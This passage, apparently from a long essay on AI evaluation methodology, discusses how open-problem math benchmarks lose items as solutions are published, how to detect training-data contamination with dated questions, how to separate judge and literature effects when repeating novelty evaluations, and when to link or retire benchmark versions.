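Removing the five solved conjectures leaves the only model that solved any of them tied with the other four at zero. The same would happen to any model whose solutions were all published before the latest cutoff, because the rule removes problems whose answers a newer model could have learned, even if an older model solved them first.

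The remaining conjectures are also harder as a group. Suppose a model with a cutoff in November resolves two of the 51. It would score 4%, hardly more than GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the full list, but it would have solved two problems that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve and that remained unsolved after OpenAI's release. Scores on a shrinking list can therefore stay level even when models improve considerably.

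The rule can also make a newer model look better than it is. Suppose two equally able models each have a 10% chance of solving any of 40 problems. The older one runs first and solves four, which are dropped after the solutions are published. Its stored score on the other 36 is zero, while the newer model would solve three or four of them on average. The newer model appears to be ahead only because the rule removed the problems the older one happened to solve.

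Luck matters in this benchmark, since GPT-6 Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts. Evaluators can remove this bias by rerunning the older model on the shared list. A run on 51 conjectures would cost up to $15,300 per model and is possible only while the developer still offers the older model.

Epoch AI adds that failures will remain informative even after solutions leak. If a later model can't solve a problem that an earlier one solved, it is presumably weaker at mathematics. Failing problem 74, which GPT-6 Astra solved every time, would be strong evidence of this, but a single failure on problem 548 would be weak evidence.

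A leaked solution may not be enough to pass a test that requires a formal proof. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages of prose, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relies on. A model that could reproduce only the prose proof would still have to do most of the formal work. This obstacle disappears if the Lean proof is also public, as it is for many of the results in OpenAI's release.

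### What ends the useful life of an item

Other collections of research problems lose items for different reasons, and some of those reasons have nothing to do with a solution.

| Collection | How it checks answers | What ends an item's useful life |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | Lean proof or disproof | Somebody publishes a resolution and a model trains on it |
| HorizonMath | Numerical or exhaustive check by a program | Somebody publishes the formula or object; for records, only a proof that the record is optimal |
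| FrontierMath: Open Problems | A separate program for each problem | A solution, a faulty checking program, low importance, or doubt that a solution exists |
| Formal Conjectures | Lean proof | A proof, after which the statement stays in the library as a solved problem |
| First Proof | Expert referees | The organisers publish the proofs |

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. For some, the model must find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only calculate as a decimal. The formula passes if it agrees with the reference value to 20 digits, or to as many as anyone has verified, which is strong evidence but not proof that it is correct. For others, the model must construct an object nobody has found, such as a particular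 kind of matrix, and a program checks every required property.

In the problems about records, a model passes by beating the best published result, for example with a denser packing of spheres. When somebody sets a new record, the problem can stay in the benchmark, but the maintainer has to raise the passing threshold. If the record rises from 100 to 101 and the threshold stays the same, a model could pass by reproducing the 101 result from its training data, without discovering anything. Once the threshold is raised, a construction that passed in spring can fail in autumn, so pass rates from different dates need to be reported with the threshold used.

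Wang, Motwani and colleagues write that because the solutions are unknown, they don't exist in any training data. This was true of the unsolved problems at first, but the same paper reports six new results, three each from GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and future models may train on the appendix that details them. The argument never applied to the problems with known solutions that the set includes for calibration.

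Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* has lost problems for the most varied reasons. Its change log covers a set that grew to 50 problems in July 2026. That month Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs might have rejected correct solutions, and a third because it no longer seemed important enough. It had already removed one in March after deciding that no solution would be publishable in its own right. It also removed a problem that asked for a counterexample, after losing confidence that there was one small enough to check. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in the set have no solution of the required kind.

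The count of problems solved by AI can change without any new mathematics. Until September 2026, Epoch AI counted a solution as AI's only if AI had found it alone, and labeled joint work as human. It then added a third label, "human + AI", moved several problems to it, and suggested counting these as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. Following that suggestion increases the number of AI solutions for the same set of results.

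Formal Conjectures, a library maintained by Google DeepMind, contains Lean statements of both open and solved problems, so a conjecture that is solved changes category instead of being removed. A solved conjecture can still test whether a model can write a formal proof, but it no longer tests discovery. FrontierMath Erdős took 50 of its 68 statements from this library.

Counting resolved statements in such a library can overstate how many problems were solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes an earlier experiment in which a proof-searching agent tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the library and resolved nine. Those nine belonged to seven problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes weaker variants. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously resolved.

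A problem can also be solved before its benchmark is published. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) introduces a set of open problems in algebraic combinatorics, and other mathematicians published solutions to two of them while the paper was in preparation.

### Solved problems that nobody has published

First Proof falls between open problems and ordinary questions. Its organisers ask mathematicians for short results that they have proved in their own research but not yet published. A model can't have learned the proof, yet the organisers know that one exists and roughly how hard it is. They don't have that assurance with an open problem, so if every model fails on one, it may be out of reach for everybody.

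In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten such results and gave AI companies and the public a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared correct. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to prove six, though experts disagreed about one of them. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes the round as an experiment with no funding and no formal grading.

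The second round was stricter. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the best model got six or seven basically right.

The two rounds used different problems, grading and conditions, so comparing their results doesn't show that AI had barely improved. Rerunning the February problems on newer models wouldn't reliably show how much AI had improved either, because the proofs don't stay private. The whole set expires at once, and each new round needs more unpublished results and another panel of referees.

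### How quickly open problems run out

The supply of well-known open problems fell sharply in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with Anthropic's Claude.

FrontierMath Erdős lost a quarter of its conjectures in two to three months. If it kept losing the same share of the remaining ones each month, the list would halve in five to seven months. The actual pace could be slower, because many of the losses came from a single release and easier problems tend to go first, or faster, because models are improving. Even so, a list of famous problems chosen today may not last a year as a benchmark.

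Famous open problems do not seem less likely than others to be solved by AI. ProofAtlas, a website that tracks progress in mathematics, has language models compare open problems in pairs to rank them by importance. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of the site's top 500. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and claimed full or partial solutions to 372 (9%).

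Open problems can also lose value gradually. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) lists 243 of its 500 entries as open with some special cases solved, and 238 as simply open. If evaluators remove only fully resolved problems, the partly solved ones stay in the benchmark, even though a later model can learn from the published partial work and may have much less left to do.

The site dates each edition, preserves its ranks, and keeps resolved problems from earlier editions available, so an evaluator can reconstruct the list as it stood on a given day. The problems' statuses are less dependable, because only 148 of the 500 entries have separately dated notes, and an edition's date does not mean that anyone searched the literature that day.

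Benchmark makers could write any number of new open problems, but few would be worth solving. Finding some very distant digit of pi, for example, would teach mathematicians nothing. Tao warned in September 2026 that people are using up the good problems in a "non-renewable fashion".

*OEIS Open* (2026) draws on a larger supply of unsolved problems. It contains 492 conjectures that software translated into Lean from an encyclopedia of number sequences. It can lose more problems than a set of 68 hand-picked ones and still be useful, and its size makes scores more precise. However, nobody has established how much these conjectures matter, so a model could solve dozens of them without producing anything of interest to mathematicians.

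### Questions written after the cutoff

Benchmarks that only need to rank models can use ordinary questions with known answers, provided the questions are new. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records the day each one appeared, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems from after its training cutoff. LiveBench covers more subjects, including mathematics, reasoning and language. It bases many of its questions on recent competitions, papers and news articles, and replaces older questions in successive releases. Software can check the answers in both benchmarks, so new questions don't need a panel of referees.

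To compare several models fairly, the evaluator uses only questions released after the latest cutoff among the models. Epoch AI plans the same rule for its conjectures, but it does much less damage here because it drops questions for their age, whether or not any model answered them correctly, and new questions refill the set.

The cost is that the newest models have the fewest eligible questions. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and it answers $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

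$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points with 400 questions and 6.9 with 50, so 50 eligible questions are too few to distinguish two models that are a few points apart.

The protection also depends on continued updates. A benchmark with "live" in its name may not have been updated recently, and once its newest question is older than a model's training cutoff, it is as exposed as any other public test. Evaluators should therefore report the dates of the questions used along with the score.

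### What a drop after the cutoff shows

Dated questions can help evaluators check for contamination. If a model does clearly better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, it may have memorised some of the earlier answers. Models have shown such drops on LiveCodeBench and other benchmarks. However, *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the drop can appear or vanish depending on how the questions are written, even when the source material is the same.

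The researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into questions that take more than five steps to solve, and people removed 47 faulty ones, leaving 1,643. Eight models, two from each of four developers, then answered the questions without web access. Each developer's two models had different training cutoffs, so a change at one date could not explain a drop in accuracy across all eight.

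Scores did not generally drop on questions from after the models' cutoffs. In physics, all eight models did better on these questions, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. Across both subjects, the average rise was 2.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78), which implies a rise of only about 0.8 points in mathematics.

Memory can't explain higher scores on the later questions, so those questions were probably a little easier. The confidence interval is also too narrow, because Zhang, Dev and colleagues treat the 16 combinations of model and subject as independent. The models answered the same questions, so a run of easy ones would have raised all their scores.

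The researchers then blanked out important terms in the same papers' abstracts and asked the models to fill them in. This time the scores fell after the cutoff.

| Model | Source of the abstracts | Before the cutoff (%) | After the cutoff (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 400 papers from the new collection | 49.7 | 49.0 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 400 papers from the new collection | 40.0 | 37.7 | −2.3 |
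| Llama 4 Scout | 400 papers from the new collection | 34.2 | 32.7 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | RealMath, an earlier benchmark | 33.9 | 30.0 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | RealMath, an earlier benchmark | 48.1 | 42.9 | −5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RealMath, an earlier benchmark | 45.1 | 41.5 | −3.5 |

A language model graded the answers to produce these figures. The drops on the new collection are small, and Llama 4 Scout improved by half a point under one of the two other measures, which count overlapping words. The drops on RealMath are larger and appear under all three measures.

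The LiveCodeBench experiment is more relevant to working benchmarks. Models had done clearly worse on problems from after the cutoff, but this drop disappeared when Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a language model rewrite the problems without changing the underlying solutions. They also studied models whose training documents they knew, using influence functions to estimate how much each document contributed to an answer. A paper was among the most influential documents when a question copied its wording, but the source was much harder to identify for questions generated from the same papers.

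These results may mean that models do better on problems whose wording they saw in training. If so, the original drop on LiveCodeBench did reflect contamination, and rewriting the problems removed the advantage. But rewriting may also have changed the problems' difficulty, and the experiment does not fully separate the two effects. A drop alone is weak evidence of contamination, because later questions may just be harder or use newer terms.

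The results are stronger evidence against the opposite inference, that level scores before and after a cutoff mean the model wasn't trained on the material. The older papers were online well before the models' cutoffs and were the kind of text that developers train on, yet scores on the generated questions didn't drop after the cutoffs.

A model with an earlier cutoff can help explain why another model scores lower on newer questions. In a hypothetical example, a model trained before any of the questions appeared scores 50% on the January batch and 46% on the June batch. It can't have seen either, so the June questions were probably about four points harder. If another model, with a March cutoff, falls from 60% to 50% on the same batches, about six points of its drop remain unexplained, and memory of the January questions is a plausible cause. This assumes that harder questions lower both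 models' scores equally, which is more plausible when their scores are close.

### Freshness against comparability

A fixed set of questions lets evaluators compare scores from different years, but the longer the questions stay public, the more of any rise in scores may come from models memorizing the answers. New questions reduce that risk, but their scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If one model scored 60% on last year's questions and another scores 65% on this year's, the five-point difference has no clear meaning until evaluators put both versions' scores on a common scale.

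An evaluator choosing between current models should favor the newest questions, because every candidate can be tested on them on the same day and last year's scores don't matter. To measure progress over several years, an evaluator needs to keep some items the same, even if this allows some contamination, and add new items that would reveal the contamination.

Rewriting old questions is a possible compromise because it keeps the underlying problem but removes the familiar wording. The LiveCodeBench result is encouraging, but a rewritten question may be easier or harder than the original, so evaluators have to test the older models on it too. Rewording helps little with open problems, because a model that has learned a proof can use it however the conjecture is phrased.

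For an open-problem benchmark, keeping the original result with its date and conditions is better than recalculating it on the problems that remain unsolved. GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, with one attempt and $300 for each. Later solutions can't make that result false. Its score on only the conjectures that remain unsolved would be zero, which is also correct but shows only that the model solved none of the problems that nobody else had solved either.

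## How to repeat an evaluation and separate the causes of change

When a novelty score falls between two rounds of testing, the literature may have grown, the judge may have changed, or both. An evaluator can separate these causes by judging the same outputs again and changing one thing at a time, but this requires good records from the first round. Such records are often missing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarking and reports that it is often difficult to trace who made a benchmark's data, when and how.

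### What to keep from the first round

| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| The outputs, unaltered, with the date and the model that produced them | Judging the same items again |
| The reference pool, with its reference date and assessment date | Repeating the judgment without newer publications |
| The search queries, the search tool and the documents it returned | Telling a new publication from a better search |
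| The judge's exact version, prompt and settings | Running the old judge again |
| The evidence for each verdict, including the publication date of the closest match | Separating later work from earlier work found late |

Evaluators need evidence for judging an idea new as well as for judging it not new. When an idea is judged new, the record should name the closest work the assessor found and explain why it did not count as a match. In the earlier irrigation pipe example, whoever came across the 1998 thesis could then check whether the first assessor had missed it or had read and dismissed it. The pool was incomplete if the first assessor missed the thesis, whereas a dismissal means the two assessors disagree about what counts as a match.

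Researchers have tried several parts of this procedure separately. Epstein used saved replies to correct the scores in a medical benchmark, and the organisers of the protein-function competitions rescored stored predictions as new findings came in. Other teams have changed the judge while keeping the literature fixed, or the reverse. For novelty benchmarks, the four-way comparison and the survival curves described below are still proposals.

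### Two figures for the same outputs

An evaluator should report both the share of outputs that were new when produced and the share still unmatched today. To calculate the first, the evaluator keeps the reference date $r$ at the day of production and moves the assessment date $a$ forward. To calculate the second, the evaluator moves both dates to the present.

In an invented example, a team stores 200 research ideas in March 2025, and its judge rates 120 of them as new. A year later, the same judge compares all 200 with an updated pool of papers and rates 96 as new. Of the 24 ideas that no longer count as new, the stored evidence shows that 18 match only papers published after March 2025. The other six match older work that the first search missed.

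| | Reported in March 2025 | Revised in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New when produced | 120 (60%) | 114 (57%) |
| Still unmatched | 120 (60%) | 96 (48%) |

The 18 later matches lower only the second figure, and the six earlier matches lower both. If an idea has both kinds of match, the team should count it as an earlier match, since it was never new.

Evaluators have to update the share still unmatched whenever the literature grows, but they update the share new when produced only if someone finds earlier work that the evaluation missed or corrects a clear mistake in a verdict. If they published only the 48%, they would make the system look less original than it was, and if they kept quoting the 60%, they would hide six errors.

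### Separating the pool from the judge

Suppose the team also has a newer judge in 2026 and runs both judges with both pools. The table shows the percentage of the 200 ideas that each judge rates as new with each pool.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old pool | 60 | 52 |
| New pool | 48 | 42 |

A team that compared only its first result with its latest one would see a fall of 18 points, from 60% to 42%. The full table allows the team to divide that fall between the two causes. Updating the pool costs 12 points with the old judge and 10 with the new one. Changing the judge costs 8 points with the old pool and 6 with the new one. The averages are

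$$\text{pool} = \frac{(60-48)+(52-42)}{2} = 11, \qquad \text{judge} = \frac{(60-52)+(48-42)}{2} = 7,$$

and they add up to the 18 points. Game theorists call this way of sharing a total the *Shapley value*. It averages over the orders in which the changes could have happened, so the result does not depend on whether the team updated the pool or the judge first.

The two changes also overlap. Starting from the first result, the new pool alone costs 12 points and the new judge alone costs 8, which would make 20 if the effects simply added up. The missing 2 points are the *interaction*:

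$$42 - 48 - 52 + 60 = 2.$$

In the simplest case, 24 ideas lose their label because of the pool and 16 because of the judge. Four ideas are in both groups, so 36 lose the label in total. The averages split this overlap equally between pool and judge only by convention, so the team should publish all four percentages along with the averages.

The pool effect still combines the effects of later work and of earlier work that was found late. Using the old judge and the stored evidence, evaluators can attribute 9 of its 12 points to later work and 3 to earlier work.

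Some of the judge effect may be random, since a language model can give a different verdict on the same idea when asked again. Let $b$ be the number of ideas that lose the label "new" between two cells of the table, $c$ the number that gain it, and $n$ the number of ideas. The standard error of the change is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If 16 ideas lose the label under the new judge and none gain it, the 8-point effect has a standard error of 1.9 points. If 46 lose it and 30 gain it, the effect is the same size, but its standard error is 4.3 points, and chance could plausibly explain the change. The second case is realistic, since Sternlicht and colleagues found that a quarter to a third of verdicts reversed when the prompt changed. A 2-point interaction would be too small to distinguish from chance. Running each judge twice on the same material would show how much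 its verdicts vary when nothing else changes.

### Control items

A team that saved its old pool of literature doesn't need separate control items. When the new judge assesses the 200 stored ideas against that pool, neither the ideas nor the literature has changed, so every idea serves as a control.

Evaluators need control items when the judge searches a live index, or when the judges are people, whose earlier state of mind nobody can restore. Each control needs its own fixed packet of documents, and the judge must decide from that packet alone. Some packets should contain a clear match for the idea and others none. If the judge rejects more of the ideas without a match than before, it has become stricter. If it also accepts more of the ideas with a match, it has become less reliable.

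A few controls give only a rough correction. When Zhang and colleagues used each researcher's repeated idea to correct the apparent gain in the AI ideas, they estimated a change of −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

The controls should also resemble the outputs under test. Controls taken only from published papers would have missed GPT-5.4's instability on machine-written ideas.

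### Survival curves for novelty labels

When a benchmark adds new outputs every month, its labels differ in age, and older labels have had more time to become invalid. A *survival curve* accounts for this by showing the share of labels still valid at each age. Medical researchers use the same method to follow patients after treatment.

The evaluator first has to define the event that removes each label from an idea. An idea loses the label "new when produced" when someone discovers earlier matching work, and the loss is dated to the day of that discovery. It loses the label "still unmatched" when later matching work appears, and the loss is dated to that work's publication. Ideas with earlier matches do not belong on the "still unmatched" curve, because they were never new.

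The "new when produced" curve shows how quickly people find mistakes in the first verdicts. Only the "still unmatched" curve shows ideas losing novelty as others publish them.

Many labels will still stand at the last check, and the evaluator cannot assume that they will stand forever. Statisticians call such items *censored*. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each label only up to the last time anyone searched for a match:

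$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of labels under observation just before age $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number refuted at that age. Suppose a team searches for matches to 100 labelled ideas when each is six months old and refutes ten labels. Of the 90 left, 40 are too recent for another search. The team searches again for the other 50 at twelve months and refutes five. The estimated share surviving a year is

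$$\left(1 - \frac{10}{100}\right)\left(1 - \frac{5}{50}\right) = 0.81.$$

A simple count would give 85% because it treats the 40 recent ideas as if they had already passed the second search. The estimate assumes that ideas stop being tracked for reasons unrelated to their chances of failing, so it would be misleading if the team stopped checking the ideas that looked safest.

Novelty labels appear to decay faster when evaluators search harder for earlier work. Suppose 100 ideas are labeled novel, but 30 of them have undiscovered forerunners. A team that finds 5% of the remaining forerunners each month will refute about eight labels in six months, leaving 92% standing. A team that finds 20% a month will refute about 22, leaving 78%. The ideas are equally original in both cases, and both figures would eventually level off at 70%.

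Publicity, like a more thorough search, reduces the number of results that count as new. Within a week of the paper's release, an outside reader prompted the last cut to Google DeepMind's count of new Erdős solutions. An evaluator can reduce this problem by running the same search on every idea at the same fixed ages and recording outsiders' discoveries separately. If the search tool improves, the evaluator can run the old and new versions once on the same ideas to measure how many extra refutations come from the tool.

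### Search systems retested on later documents

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have gone furthest in repeating evaluations on changed collections of documents. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) ran 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, against technical documentation from October 2024 and October 2025. For both dates, the same language model, Command A, judged which documents supported each of 640 key facts from the original answers.

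LangChain's documentation shrank by two thirds during that year, but the 2025 collection still supported all but one of the facts. Other projects' documentation now contained much of the same information, and LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. The rankings of 14 search models were mostly stable. Only one of the 91 possible pairs of models changed order when ranked by the share of relevant documents found in the first 50 results, and about 14 pairs did when ranked by how many of the key facts the first 20 results covered.

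This is encouraging for keeping old questions and updating the pool. But the key facts came from the old answers, so the experiment shows only that documents supporting those answers still exist. It doesn't test whether a programmer should still follow the advice.

LongEval, an annual campaign within the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum (CLEF), tests search systems over time on a larger scale. Teams train a system once, and the organisers test it on later snapshots of a collection. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-search task with training data from the French search engine Qwant, covering June 2022 to February 2023. The tests used monthly snapshots from March to August 2023, and users' clicks determined which documents counted as relevant.

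The main score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. If a system scores $s_1$ on the first snapshot and $s_t$ on a later one, its *relative change* is

$$RC = \frac{s_1 - s_t}{s_1},$$

so a positive value means a loss. The organisers also compare each system with a *pivot*, an unchanged reference system that faces the same snapshots. They use BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. If the pivot scores $p_1$ and $p_t$, two further measures are

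$$DRI = \frac{s_1}{p_1} - \frac{s_t}{p_t}, \qquad ER = \frac{s_t - p_t}{s_1 - p_1}.$$

The *delta relative improvement* (DRI) is negative when a system improves relative to the pivot. The *effect ratio* (ER) is 1 when the system keeps the lead it had at the start. The ratio is unreliable when that lead was tiny. One system that began almost level with BM25 ended with an effect ratio of 24, although it had fallen behind.

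The best systems of 2025 were not the most stable. The highest score in March 2023 was 0.546, but the same system scored 0.368 by August, while BM25's score fell only from 0.282 to 0.254. Several leading systems reused clicks from earlier months, which may explain both their high scores and their large losses. The ranking of the systems changed little between March and August (Kendall's tau of 0.89).

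A smaller task on scientific papers shows why a pivot or another control is necessary. One full-text system scored 0.102 on queries from late 2024 and 0.292 on queries from January 2025. But when Cancellieri and colleagues standardised its results against those of all participants on each query, its score rose only from 0.818 to 0.836, so the second test was probably easier for nearly all of them.

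CLEF says the 2026 edition of LongEval focuses on scholarly search and on models of its users. LongEval now has four tasks, covering search, topic extraction, simulated users and answers generated from retrieved documents. In *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, Wu and Yang (2026) give official results for the main search task, including those of their own systems, on three snapshots from 2025.

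| System | March–May | June–August | September–November | Relative change | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on titles and abstracts (pivot) | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0 |
| Qwen3 embeddings of titles and abstracts | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 | 0.452 | −0.047 |
| BM25 on full text | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 0.445 | −0.071 |
| BM25 on full text, adjusted for publication dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 | 0.368 | −0.230 |

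The pivot lost nearly half its score although its formula stayed the same. The Qwen3 system lost a smaller share of its score than the pivot but scored lower in every period, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a system. The system that used publication dates had the highest scores and the smallest loss. Wu and Yang did not test whether the differences between systems were statistically significant.

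These figures do not isolate the effect of new documents, because LongEval's snapshots can all differ in their documents, queries and relevance judgments at the same time. Wu and Yang report that, in the training data for the first snapshot, all the documents judged relevant dated from before March 2025. This suggests that papers added that spring mostly competed with the relevant results and did not add new ones. A LongEval score is therefore good evidence of how a system copes with a changing service, but separating the causes would take something like the four-way comparison, which includes running the old queries on the new documents and the new queries on the old documents.

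### Linking versions of a benchmark

An evaluator who updates a benchmark's questions can keep some of the old ones to compare the two versions. Suppose model X scored 60% on last year's version and model Y scored 65% on this year's. The versions share 100 questions, on which X got 58% and Y got 70%. Y leads by 12 points on identical questions but by only 5 on the full versions, so this year's version is probably harder.

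Contamination can make the link between versions unreliable, because the shared questions have been public longest. If Y memorised some of them, its 12-point lead overstates its advantage, and the new version will look harder than it is. Keeping the shared questions private reduces this risk.

Evaluators can also link two benchmarks through shared models. If they test enough of the same models on both, the scores show how the benchmarks differ in difficulty, even when they have no questions in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, with 1,324 scores covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI maintains a current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

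Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so the formula predicts a score of 25% for a model with a capability of 140 and 72% for one with a capability of 150.

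The same formula works for models X and Y. If the slope is 1 for both versions and for the shared questions, X's estimated score on this year's version is about 52%, which would make Y's lead 13 points instead of 5.

The predicted scores depend only on the differences between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change them. The scale therefore needs fixed points, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because little can be learned about capability from scores near the floor or ceiling. Results like the 0% and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős would not count towards those four. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have scored well.

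Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as separate entries. Models with scores on both versions link the two sets of results, so Epoch AI doesn't have to treat a score on the old version as equal to the same score on the new one. Listing them separately may give FrontierMath extra weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would count it nearly twice in their method, which uses average scores instead of results on individual questions.

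The scale also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. This assumption holds fairly well on average, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. If a new version of a benchmark contains more coding tasks, a model's linked score could rise because the mix of skills has changed.

A linked scale also needs a date. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that all the values are estimated together, so a model's value can shift slightly when other models' results arrive. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used a frozen copy of the data from April 2026 and archived the underlying benchmark scores so that anyone who repeats the analysis can use the same values.

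No one appears to have linked versions of a novelty benchmark in this way. The natural shared items would be stored outputs, judged under both the old and new rules. Shared models would be less useful because a model that produces new ideas each round may do better or worse by chance.

### When to warn users or retire a benchmark

Some benchmarks are too damaged or outdated to be worth linking. San Joaquin and colleagues propose seven grounds for *deprecating* a benchmark, which means advising people not to use it for current or future models. Deprecation can cover the whole benchmark or only some of its items.

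| Ground | What has gone wrong | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the ceiling | Left open |
| Contamination | Models have memorised items | Usually partial: remove the leaked items |
| Statistical bias | A model can score well by favouring the commonest answer | Usually partial: rebalance the items |
| Many annotation errors | Stored answers or labels are wrong | Partial or full, depending on how many |
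| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters or is effectively solved | Usually full |
| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification no longer fits how people use the systems | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | Left open |

The "needle in a haystack" test, for example, relies on an invalidated assumption. It asks a model to find a single fact in a long text, but many real applications require the model to find several facts and reason about them together.

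The proposal sets no numerical thresholds, and San Joaquin and colleagues want the criteria to develop through precedent, like case law. This avoids arbitrary cut-offs but allows delay, and they note that AI companies have little incentive to retire a benchmark on which their models do well. They would therefore let government agencies or industry panels deprecate a benchmark when its makers have abandoned it or refuse to act, and the makers could appeal.

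The process is to review the benchmark regularly, publish a report on its faults, and notify users through the channels used for the original release. The report should identify the parts that remain valid, suggest a replacement, and explain how to read past results. Benchmark makers should plan for this from the start by numbering versions, naming a contact person, and arranging an archive.

The proposal includes two hypothetical notices based on real faults in SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix reported software problems. The notice for the original version states that past scores are invalid for comparison, because reviewers had filtered out 68.3% of the samples they checked. The notice for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version whose faults affect fewer tasks, recommends recalculating old scores without the affected tasks, which is possible only if evaluators kept the result for each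 task.

None of the seven grounds quite covers a novelty label that has become outdated. Adding a reference date would fix many such labels without retiring anything. An evaluator could also attach a warning when the measured judge effect is as large as the difference between the systems being compared, since their ranking may then depend on the choice of judge.

### Cost, withdrawn models and changing search indexes

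The team in the example already has the result for the old judge and old pool, but filling the rest of the four-way table takes 600 new verdicts, compared with 200 for an ordinary second round. If experts spent ten minutes on each, the 400 extra verdicts would take about 67 hours.

Judging a random quarter of the ideas would cut the work by three quarters but double the standard errors. The standard error of the 12-point pool effect with the old judge would rise from about 2.3 points to 4.6, which is still precise enough to detect an effect of that size but not to measure the interaction. The team can also skip ideas that the old judge rejected because of a specific earlier work, since a larger pool still contains that work. This shortcut is unsafe for judges that give only a general score and for measures like relative neighbour density, on which an idea can look newer as the pool grows.

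Separating the causes is harder if the developer has shut down the model that served as the old judge, because the team can't run it on the new pool. The team can still run the new judge on both pools. With the original result, this gives 60%, 52% and 42% in the example, so the team could attribute 8 points to the judge and 10 to the pool. These figures are close to the averages of 7 and 11 only because the interaction is small, which the team can't check without the fourth percentage.

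The best protection is to run the old and new judges side by side before the old one is withdrawn. An open-weight model is safer still because the team can download its parameters and keep a copy. It may be a weaker judge than the leading commercial models, but it could assess a fixed sample in every round while a stronger model supplies the main verdicts.

Search indexes also change without notice. Even with a filter that excludes papers published after March 2025, a search may return different results than it did in March 2025, because the search company may since have added old theses or changed how it ranks results. A new search with the old date limit can find earlier work that the first search missed, but to isolate the judge's effect, the team needs the documents that the first search returned.

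Earlier versions of some collections are easy to recover. Kuissi and colleagues could rebuild the documentation of October 2024 because GitHub, which hosts it, keeps earlier versions. A team may not be allowed to store or share full texts from commercial databases, but it can save each document's identifier, its position in the results and the short passage on which the verdict depends. A later assessor could then check most of the matches, but could not fully repeat a verdict that nothing similar existed.
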